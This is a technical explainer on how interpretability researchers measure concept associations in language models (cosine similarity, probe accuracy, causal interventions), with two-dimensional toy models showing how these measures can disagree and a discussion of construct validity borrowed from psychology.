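# When cosine similarity, probe accuracy and causal effect disagree about an association in a model

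## Three ways to measure whether a model associates two concepts

Interpretability research studies the numbers a trained neural network computes between input and output, and what those numbers represent. Many claims in the field are that a model associates one concept with another, such as an occupation with a gender or a person's name with a year. To support such a claim, researchers compare the directions that represent the two concepts in the network's internal space, test how well a simple classifier can recover one concept from the network's representation of the other, or alter the representation of one concept and record how output that expresses the other changes. These measurements can support opposite conclusions about the same pair of concepts in the same network.

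*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, associates "nurse" with "female". It mainly uses versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In its example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" at a probability of 22.4% and with "he" at 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1.

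A model's preference for "she" after "nurse" needs to be compared with its preference after other job titles, because it might favor "she" after any of them. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found a similar tendency in a recent base model, meaning one trained only to predict the next word. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the model overestimated the share of women relative to US labor statistics. Even with this comparison, the preference describes only the model's input and output, whereas the three measures concern what happens inside the model.

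### Activations, layers and concept directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one list of numbers for each token. That list is the activation. In a transformer, the standard design today, the activation works as a running sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in essence as follows:

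activation after layer n = activation after layer n − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention modules move information from one token to another, and MLP blocks (small networks inside the layer) transform it at each token separately. Both add their results to the sum. A final linear layer, the language-model head, turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token.

An activation of d numbers is an arrow in d-dimensional space. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. According to the linear representation hypothesis, at least some concepts correspond to fixed directions in this space. If so, the inner product of an activation with such a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the output toward the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.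 The measures below, in their most common forms, all rely on this hypothesis.

The simplest way to obtain a concept direction is a difference of means:

v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

To find the direction v for "female", a researcher averages the activations for sentences about women and subtracts the average for sentences about men. For "nurse", the researcher compares sentences about nurses with sentences about people in other jobs in the same way. Any other difference between the two sets of sentences also affects v. If the nurse sentences contain "she" more often than the others, the nurse direction will include a gender component, and the association the researcher later measures may come from the choice of sentences.

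A researcher can also get a concept's direction in activation space from the weights of a probe, which is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict the concept from activations. This direction can point a different way from the difference of means, because training favors directions along which the two groups separate cleanly and discounts those along which activations vary a lot for other reasons. So one concept can have two defensible directions in the same layer.

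A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields directions in bulk, and nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, usually several times longer than h. A decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by its coefficient. Training minimizes

‖h − decoder(z)‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of z)

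The first term penalizes bad reconstructions and the second drives most coefficients to zero, so only a few features are active for any one token. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. These names are provisional because, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a description that predicts when a feature activates does not confirm what the feature causes. Barez and colleagues also describe absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. A "female" feature might be inactive on texts about nurses because a "nurse" feature already represents that content. A search for features that are active together would then miss the association.

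### The cosine of two directions

With a direction a for "nurse" and a direction b for "female", the first measure is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of a and b runs from −1 to 1. If a represents nurses and b points from men to women, a positive value counts as an association of nurses with women and a negative value as an association with men. The same formula applies to SAE features, with their decoder directions as a and b.

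How large a cosine must be to mean anything depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, half of all pairs of random vectors have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. In thousands of dimensions, almost none do. If we rotate the space so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The coordinate itself averages zero, since positive and negative values are equally likely. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which for d = 4,096 is 1/64, or about 0.016. In that many dimensions, even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

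This baseline is lenient. Activations are spread unevenly through their space, and so are the directions computed from them. If all the concept directions in a layer lay in a subspace of 100 dimensions, the cosines of unrelated pairs would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the same result would be unremarkable. In addition, under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so its feature directions cannot all be at right angles, and some small overlaps exist only for lack of room. A better comparison would be with the cosines between "female" and other real concepts, such as fifty other occupations and concepts that have no connection to gender, all computed in the same way as the cosine for "nurse".

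### Decoding one concept from the other

A linear probe computes

prediction = g(W·h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are weights that training adjusts, and g turns the raw score into a label. Decodability is the accuracy of these predictions on inputs that played no part in the training.

Probe accuracy is harder to define for two concepts than for one, because a text such as "The nurse said that" names an occupation but no gender, so the probe has no correct gender label to predict. Cross-decoding gets around this by training the probe on texts that state a gender and scoring it on the labels of the other concept. For example, a researcher runs the gender probe on sentences about nurses and mechanics and counts every "female" prediction as a prediction of "nurse". In a balanced set, 50% accuracy means that the probe does not distinguish the two jobs, and 90% means that it separates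 them almost as well as if it had been trained to. Alternatively, the researcher can take gender labels from outside the texts, such as the majority gender of each occupation in labor statistics, and train a probe to predict them from texts that name only the occupation.

Cross-decoding is arithmetically linked to the cosine. Suppose the gender probe has weights w and the difference-of-means direction for "nurse" is v. The gap between the probe's average score on nurse sentences and its average score on the others is w·v, which equals ‖w‖ ‖v‖ cos(w, v). Accuracy depends on this gap and on how widely the scores scatter, so a small cosine with very little scatter can give higher accuracy than a larger cosine with a lot of scatter.

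The obvious baseline for a probe is chance accuracy, which is the share of the more common label. That is 50% in a balanced set, but 80% if four-fifths of the occupations on the list are mostly male. On a small test set, a probe can score above or below chance by luck. With 100 balanced examples, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

Above-chance accuracy is not enough to show an association, because a probe can learn distinctions that the representation does not meaningfully encode. Suppose we have one averaged activation, with 4,096 coordinates, for each of 84 occupations. A linear probe has far more weights than points to fit, so it can generally reproduce any assignment of "male" and "female" to those occupations, even a random one.

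Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a baseline. They probed ELMo, a language model of 2018, for parts of speech, a task with 45 possible labels. For the matching control task they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing what goes with it. They then defined

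selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was almost equally accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting in probes at the time, did not reliably help.

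Control accuracy also depends on the representation being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on a random-label task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although it was the most selective on another test in the same paper. The paper attributes the problem to the assumption that a representation cannot contain information relevant to random labels. This objection is reasonable because those labels depend on the identity of the word, so a representation that makes the word easy to identify also makes the control task easier.

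More recent control tasks tailor the random labels to a specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. The probes had to predict whether an activation, transplanted into another run, would let the model recover the answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference in AUROC, a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

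In the nurse example, the probe may simply memorize a gender for each occupation. A control for this assigns each occupation a random gender, trains the probe on those labels, and tests it on new sentences about the same occupations. A stricter design holds out whole occupations, so the probe trains on sentences about mechanics and librarians but not nurses, and can't use a memorized list when tested on nurses.

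### Decodable and used

If the probe passes all these checks, gender can be decoded from the model's representation of "nurse", but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting another property that correlates with gender, such as anything that distinguishes caring professions from others. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

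Joshi and colleagues use terms from causal inference to distinguish probes from interventions. A probe estimates an association between activations and labels, while an intervention estimates how changing the activations affects the output. Their example is refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. If an activation predicts refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to remove the probe's direction from the activation and measure how much the model's performance changes.

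### Changing one concept and measuring the other

An intervention needs a number for the output. For pronouns a convenient choice is the log-odds,

L = log p("she") − log p("he")

and the causal effect is L after the intervention minus L before it. In the GPT-2 example of Vig and colleagues, L is about 1.98 after "The nurse said that" and about −2.57 after "The man said that". Exchanging one word of the input thus moved L by about 4.5, which gives a rough sense of scale for interventions inside the network.

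To test whether a model associates nurses with women, a researcher has to alter the "nurse" concept and measure how the probability of "she" changes. If the researcher adds the female direction instead and "she" becomes more likely, this shows only that the direction affects pronouns.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation and lets the computation continue:

h′ = h + αv

Here v would be the nurse direction, and the sentence would name no occupation, as in "The person said that". If L rises with the strength α, activating "nurse" is enough to shift the pronoun toward "she". Very small values of α have no effect, and very large ones make the text so incoherent that almost any direction will disturb the pronouns. A steering vector may also act on several features at once, so a rise in L shows that the vector influences the pronoun, but not which features it acted through.

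Ablation works in the opposite direction. It starts from "The nurse said that" and removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

With an SAE, the researcher instead sets the coefficient of one feature to zero, which subtracts that feature's contribution. If L falls, the model was relying on what she removed. If L does not change, the model may still have been relying on it, since the same information may reach the output through another direction or layer. Some studies therefore train a new probe after the removal. Zero is also an arbitrary value, so some researchers use the average value over many inputs, which disturbs the activation less.

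Swapping, also known as activation patching or an interchange intervention, avoids made-up values. The researcher runs the model on a source text, "The mechanic said that", and on a base text, "The nurse said that". She then replaces the base activation, or only its component along v, with the one from the source:

h′ = h(base) − component of h(base) along v + component of h(source) along v

The inserted component is at least something the network produces for a real input. If the pronoun prediction moves toward the model's prediction for a mechanic, that component carries the difference between the two jobs that affects the choice of pronoun.

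Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a form of swapping that learns the direction through training instead of having the researcher choose it. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a hypothesis, written as a small causal model, that predicts how the output should change when a given variable takes its value from another input. DAS rotates the base and source activations, replaces a few of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Training keeps the network's weights frozen and adjusts only the rotation, so that the outputs after the swap match the predictions as often as possible. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

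Their toy network shows why the rotation is needed. It computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each input is spread over both units. The output is true if the units add up to more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores x₁ and x₂ separately. For the base input (0, 1), the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94. For the source input (1, 1), the first unit is 0.60. Moving that value into the base run should set x₁ to 1 and make the output true. But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the output stays false and the hypothesis appears to fail. Undoing the rotation first recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. Swapping the first coordinate then turns the base into (1, 1), for which the hidden units add up to 1.88, and the output becomes true, as the hypothesis predicts.

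DAS searches for a swap that succeeds and will sometimes find one by luck, so it needs its own baseline. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on their task. DAS's accuracy stayed at chance in small networks, but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, even though the networks had learned nothing.

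*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) applies DAS to a question close to the nurse one. It tests the hypothesis that a model chooses the pronoun stereotypically linked to an occupation, whatever the text has said about the person. In a search across the layers of six open models, swapping the best subspace produced the source occupation's stereotypical pronoun in 60% (OLMo-2-1B) to 90% (Gemma-2-9B) of cases. Rival hypotheses sometimes predict the same pronoun on the search data, which leaves some doubt about what the subspace represents. When Trinley and colleagues tested each hypothesis's subspace on the data meant for the others, the stereotype subspace behaved much like the one for the pronoun that the text had explicitly attached to the occupation. The results are good evidence that a subspace links occupations to pronouns, but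 weaker evidence that it represents the stereotype.

For steering, ablation and swapping, the usual baseline is a random direction, or a random set of features, of equal size. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablated groups of SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Random groups flipped 1% of answers, and the most effective groups of the same size flipped up to 27%. Without the 1%, a reader could not tell how much of the 27% came from damaging the activation in general. Random directions are easy to beat, however. By the argument about cosines, the component of a random direction along any one direction that matters for the pronoun is typically 1/64 of its length when d is 4,096. A tougher opponent for the nurse direction is the direction of another occupation, scaled to equal length. If "mechanic" raises L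 just as much, the effect has little to do with nurses. (Comparisons of this kind have a theory behind them, that of convergent and discriminant validity, which psychologists developed for their own tests.)

### When the second concept is the model's answer

Many experiments put only one concept in the input and pair it with the model's answer. The nurse example comes close to this, since "she" is a word the model outputs.

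The causal measure still consists of altering the concept and reading the model's answer. To compute the cosine, we also need a direction for the answer, which we can get by subtracting the language-model head's weights for "he" from its weights for "she". At the last layer, this direction determines which of the two words the model favors. The comparison is less meaningful for concept directions from earlier layers, because the layers in between transform the activation before it reaches the head.

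For decoding, the researcher compares a probe's prediction with the model's answer on the same run. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does this with pairs of questions, where one asks whether one thing causes another and its twin asks the reverse. A linear probe predicts the causal direction from the activation, while the model answers "Yes" or "No". A control with shuffled labels checks whether the probe is merely memorizing. The study then intervenes on the subspace that carries the causal direction, in one test by projecting it out and in another by swapping the value along it.

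The choice of labels matters more here because the model can be wrong. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. It measures the expected decade, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It trains a probe at layer 8 to predict the person's true birth year, not the year the model would state. When the model has the date wrong, an accurate probe therefore doesn't predict the model's answer. Earlier experiments found a direction in such activations that changes the stated year, so if steering along the probe's direction fails, the probe is at fault.

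## A two-dimensional example in which each measure alone says yes

The three measures can conflict even in a model with two-dimensional activations, small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a text is either about a nurse (a = +1) or about someone in another job (a = −1), and that the person is either a woman (b = +1) or a man (b = −1). Each value occurs in half of the texts. The activation is

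h = a·u_A + b·u_B

where u_A and u_B are the directions of the two concepts, A and B. A single vector r stands in for all the later layers. The output for B, which could be the log-odds of "she" over "he", is r·h.

The cosine is that of u_A and u_B. For cross-decoding, a researcher scores a linear probe for a on the values of b. Many linear probes can predict a perfectly, so let her use the maximum-margin probe, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest activations on either side. For the causal effect, she adds u_A to the activation. The output then changes by

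r·(h + u_A) − r·h = r·u_A

which is the same for every text.

### The three models

In Model I, u_A = (1, 0) and u_B = (0, 1), so the activation is (a, b). Most nurses in the texts are women and most other people are men, so a = b in 95% of texts. The later layers use only the second coordinate, so r = (0, 1). The cosine between u_A and u_B is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0. The A-probe has weights (1, 0) and is always right about a, so it is right about b in 95% of texts. But r·u_A = 0, so adding the nurse direction doesn't change the pronoun.

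Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give a similar example, with the verb on one axis and its number (singular or plural) on the other. In their invented data, "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Erasing the number axis leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb alone determines the number. They propose measuring the information under an artificial distribution in which the two components vary independently. In Model I, this would make all four combinations of a and b equally common, and the A-probe's accuracy on b would fall to 50%.

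*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proves that a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept even when its weights are at right angles to the concept's direction. In Model I, for example, r is at right angles to u_A, and the output still agrees with a in 95% of texts.

Model II keeps the two directions but makes a and b independent, so that half of the nurses are women, and sets r = (1, 1). The cosine is still 0. The A-probe still predicts a perfectly, but its accuracy on b is now 50%, no better than chance. The output is a + b, and r·u_A = 1, so adding the nurse direction raises the log-odds of "she" as much as adding the female direction.

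The 50% depends on using b, the gender in the text, as the label. If the researcher compared the probe with the sign of the model's output instead, and broke ties with a coin toss, they would agree 75% of the time. When a = b, which happens half the time, the output is +2 or −2 and its sign matches a. Otherwise the output is 0, and the probe matches the coin toss half the time.

In Model III, a and b are again independent and r = (0, 1), but u_B = (0.8, 0.6). Both directions have length 1, so the cosine is 1·0.8 + 0·0.6 = 0.8. The activation is (a + 0.8b, 0.6b), which takes four values:

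| a | b | activation |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1.8, 0.6) |
| +1 | −1 | (0.2, −0.6) |
| −1 | +1 | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1.8, −0.6) |

The two points with a = +1 lie on a line parallel to u_B, and so do the two with a = −1. The widest gap between the groups runs at right angles to those lines, which gives the maximum-margin probe the weights (0.6, −0.8). Its score is

0.6(a + 0.8b) − 0.8(0.6b) = 0.6a

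The terms in b cancel. The probe has 100% accuracy on a and 50% accuracy, which is chance, on b, even though u_A and u_B point in similar directions. The causal effect, r·u_A, is 0.

| | Cosine of u_A and u_B | Accuracy of the A-probe on b | Change in B's output after adding u_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model I | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Model II | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| Model III | 0.8 | 50% | 0 |

### What each measure depends on

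The cosine depends only on u_A and u_B. Cross-decoding depends on these directions, through the probe, and also on how often the two concepts occur together in the texts. A researcher who tested the probe of Model I on texts in which half of the nurses were men would get 50% instead of 95% with the same model weights. The causal effect depends only on u_A and r, so the mix of texts doesn't affect it in this example. In a real network, later layers are not linear, so the effect of adding a direction can vary from text to text, and the choice of texts matters for the causal effect too.

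These ingredients can vary separately, so the results can too. For example, setting r = (1, 1) in Model I gives a cosine of 0, an accuracy of 95% and an effect of 1. Similar changes produce any of the eight combinations of positive and negative results.

### When the directions are estimates

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows u_A and u_B. In practice she has to estimate them, usually from the difference of means or the weights of a probe, and each method gives a wrong estimate in one of these models.

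The difference of means gives the wrong directions in Model I. Among texts about nurses, b averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and among the others it averages −0.9. The estimated direction for A is therefore (2, 1.8) instead of a multiple of (1, 0), and the one for B is (1.8, 2). Their cosine is 7.2/7.24, or about 0.99. Steering with half of the estimated A direction, (1, 0.9), changes the output by 0.9. The model's true cosine and causal effect are exactly zero, but the unbalanced texts make the association look strong on all three measures. Maximum-margin probes would have recovered the right directions here if the data included some male nurses and some women in other jobs.

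In Model III, the probe weights are misleading. The difference of means gives the right directions, which have a cosine of 0.8. The maximum-margin weights are (0.6, −0.8) for A and (0, 1) for B, and their cosine is −0.8. Adding the A-probe's weights to the activation lowers the output for B by 0.8, but adding u_A does not change it.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why a probe's weights can be a poor choice for steering. The weights are perpendicular to the boundary that separates the two values of a concept. Steering requires the vector along which an activation has to move for the model to treat the concept as having the opposite value. These two vectors can point in different directions unless the other features are at right angles to the concept.

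The weight of −0.8 in Model III falls on a coordinate that contains only 0.6b, which carries no information about a. This weight cancels the b in the first coordinate. Researchers who decode brain recordings have the same difficulty. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes decoders that give weight to brain sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. Its remedy, the Haufe transformation, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In Model III that matrix has the rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.6, 0), which points along u_A as it should.

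*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) makes the same argument about logistic regression, a common way to train probes, and tests the alternatives on language models. It derived directions for "true" from statements about cities, then used them to push LLaMA-2-13B toward treating false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as in true statements, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. The tilt plausibly explains the gap in the smaller model, but it evidently does not make every probe direction ineffective.

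### Changing the coordinates

A more basic difficulty with the cosine is that it can change while the model's input and output stay the same. In a fourth model, u_A = (1, 0), u_B = (0, 1), a and b are independent, and r = (0, 0.6), and all three measures are negative. Multiplying every activation by the matrix M with rows (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6) turns (a, b) into (a + 0.8b, 0.6b). Changing r to (0, 1) then restores the old output, 0.6b, for every text. The result is Model III, in which the cosine is 0.8 instead of 0.

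The same construction works for any invertible matrix M. Let

h′ = Mh, u_A′ = M·u_A, r′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀr

where ᵀ marks the transpose. Then r′·h′ = r·h, so the output is unchanged, and r′·u_A′ = r·u_A, so the causal effect is unchanged as well. A probe with weights w has a counterpart with weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw that gives every text the same score, so any groups that a linear probe could separate before, it can still separate. But the cosine becomes

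cos(u_A′, u_B′) = u_AᵀMᵀM u_B / (‖M u_A‖ ‖M u_B‖)

The new cosine equals the old one for all pairs of directions only if M is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale. Other choices of M can give two directions that are not parallel any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

The causal effects match only if the researcher transforms the steering vector along with the model. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) did this for language models after shuffling their coordinates and flipping the signs of some. The effects of steering changed by less than 0.0001, although the ten most important coordinates before and after the shuffle had none in common.

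In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network on images of digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between the activations of two images changed by 0.13 on average. In a network for classifying photographs, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others gave about 37% of the images a new nearest neighbor. Cain measured cosines between activations, but cosines between concept directions are computed with the same formula.

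The other versions of a trained network can be dismissed as hypothetical only if something in training selected the coordinates the network has. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that this is not always so. For some linear models the training objective leaves the cosines undetermined, and for others the regularization (a penalty on large weights) determines them as a side effect. In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the result but attributes the problem to the objective. He argues that holding every vector to length 1 during training rules out uneven rescaling. Normalizing the vectors after training is too late, because they already contain whatever scaling the optimizer happened to produce.

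### Normalization layers and regularized probes

Transformers contain normalization layers, which pass a normalized copy of the running sum to each attention module and MLP block but do not hold the activation itself to a fixed length. The common variant RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Most choices of M change the lengths of different activations by different factors, which changes how much RMSNorm divides each one by. For example, the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have length 1.41, but the matrix above turns them into vectors of length 1.90 and 0.63, so RMSNorm would divide them by very different amounts. When activations point in many directions, no fixed change to the later weights can compensate for these differences.

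Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, say that the only freedom left in the running sum is one rotation and one change of scale, both shared by all layers. Neither affects a cosine. The rotation also requires first moving the gains into the neighboring weights. Sweeney proves that if the gains stay in place and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Cain's experiments, which inserted a matrix at a single layer of small networks, therefore overstate how arbitrary the cosines in a transformer's running sum are.

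Other parts of a transformer have more freedom. Inside an attention head, Li and Shen note, any invertible change to the query vectors can be offset in the key vectors, unless the method of encoding word positions prevents it. After the last normalization layer only the linear language-model head remains, so the original argument applies in full. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this point about whitening, a transformation that gives activations equal spread in all directions: it leaves the token predictions unchanged if the head's weights follow. The gains matter too. Since they can sit in the normalization layer or in the weights after it, a cosine computed on the layer's output depends on where they are, even though the network's predictions do not. (Several researchers propose to replace the ordinary inner product with a better one for this reason.)

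*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a further reason not to treat all coordinate systems as equal. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs can lead to a different solution. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starting points had similar directions of greatest variation. The coordinates of a trained network therefore depend partly on how it learned.

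The same sensitivity affects probes. Regularization penalizes large weights, so a regularized probe favors coordinates with large values, which need only small weights. Suppose a researcher doubles the second coordinate of Model I, so that the activation is (a, 2b), and halves the later weight on it. An unregularized maximum-margin probe for a still predicts a perfectly and b with 95% accuracy. Under a strong penalty, the weights of a logistic regression probe point along the difference of means, here (1, 1.8), and its score is proportional to a + 3.6b. This score always has the same sign as b, so the probe's accuracy on a, the concept it was trained on, drops to 95%, and its accuracy on b rises to 100%. Before the doubling, the same penalty would have given a score proportional to a + 0.9b, which always has the same sign as a.

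## Convergent and discriminant validity

We could check every measure in the two-dimensional models because we had chosen u_A, u_B and r ourselves. A trained network learns its directions, so a researcher whose three measures conflict has no known values to check them against. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety, which they can observe only through tests. They call such an unobserved property a construct, and a concrete procedure for measuring it an operationalization. If the association of "nurse" with "female" is a construct, the cosine, cross-decoding and the causal effect are three operationalizations of it.

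### A construct and its network of predictions

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the hardest case, a test with no criterion, meaning no independent measure of what the test is supposed to predict. An aptitude test can have a criterion, because investigators can correlate its scores with people's later grades. There is no comparable measure for checking a test of anxiety or a measurement of an association inside a language model.

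Their solution was the nomological network, a set of lawful relations that link the construct to observations and to other constructs. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, traces the idea to the philosophy of science of the time, in which theoretical terms were the knots of a net and laws the threads. On this view a construct gets its meaning from its position in the net. For the nurse association, a researcher might write down these predictions:

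- The model gives "she" a higher probability after "nurse" than after most other occupations.
- A gender probe gives sentences about nurses a high "female" score even when they contain no gendered words.
- Removing the nurse direction from the activation lowers the probability of "she".
- A model trained on texts in which half of the nurses are men has a weaker association.
- The strength of the association has little to do with how old the model takes nurses to be.

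When the predictions hold, the researcher gains confidence in both her measures and her theory. When one fails, she knows that a measure or the theory is flawed, but not which. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

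The network came without a procedure for applying it. According to Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, that was part of the reason Campbell and Fiske (1959) provided one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. The investigator measures several constructs, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not merely track a different construct, as a probe for praise of a restaurant's food might also respond to praise of its service.

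Suppose a researcher wants to measure how strongly a model associates each of 84 occupations with gender and with age. For gender, she computes the cosine between the occupation's direction and the "female" direction, the average score of a gender probe on sentences about the occupation, and the change in the log-odds of "she" over "he" when she adds the occupation's direction to the activation. She computes the same three measures for age, using an "old" direction, an age probe and the log-odds of "old" over "young". This gives her six measures of each occupation and 15 pairwise correlations between the measures across the 84 occupations.

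The values below are invented. Bold marks correlations between two methods applied to the same construct. The diagonal shows each measure's reliability in parentheses, because a measure's correlation with itself would always be 1. This follows the layout described in Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Reliability here is the correlation between two repetitions of the measurement, each with its own sample of sentences.

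| | Gender, cosine | Age, cosine | Gender, decoding | Age, decoding | Gender, causal | Age, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, cosine | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Age, cosine | 0.50 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Gender, decoding | **0.55** | 0.10 | (0.80) | | | |
| Age, decoding | 0.10 | **0.40** | 0.30 | (0.75) | | |
| Gender, causal | **0.35** | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.05 | (0.60) | |
| Age, causal | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.40 | (0.50) |

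*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) restates Campbell and Fiske's criteria as three questions. Do measures of the same construct correlate strongly? Do they correlate more strongly than measures of different constructs? Do measures of different constructs correlate more than expected when they share a method?

The bold values measure convergence. For gender they are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.40, which is moderate. For age they are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. With 84 occupations, the correlation between two unrelated measures has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so 0.20 is hard to tell from chance.

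The easier test of discrimination compares the bold values with correlations between pairs that share neither construct nor method, such as the cosine for gender and the decoding score for age. Those correlations are 0.05 or 0.10, and every bold value exceeds them. The harder test uses pairs that share a method but not a construct, which correlate at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40. Only the decoding score for gender passes this test in full, because its correlations with the other gender measures (0.55 and 0.40) are both higher than its correlation with the decoding score for age (0.30). The causal effect for age does worst, correlating at 0.40 with the causal effect for gender but at only 0.20 with each of the other age measures. An occupation's effect on "old" therefore predicts its effect on "she" better than it predicts the occupation's cosine or decoding score for age.

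Correlations between gender and age average 0.40 when the same method measures both and 0.07 when the methods differ. If the model really linked older occupations with women, the correlations would be high in both cases. Most of the 0.40 is therefore shared-method variance, meaning differences among occupations that come from the way of measuring. For example, if the texts used to derive the "female" and "old" directions are both informal, occupations with informal texts will have high cosines with both directions. If almost any occupation direction raises "she" and "old" a little, occupations with longer directions will have larger effects on both. Scaling all directions to the same length would remove this second problem.

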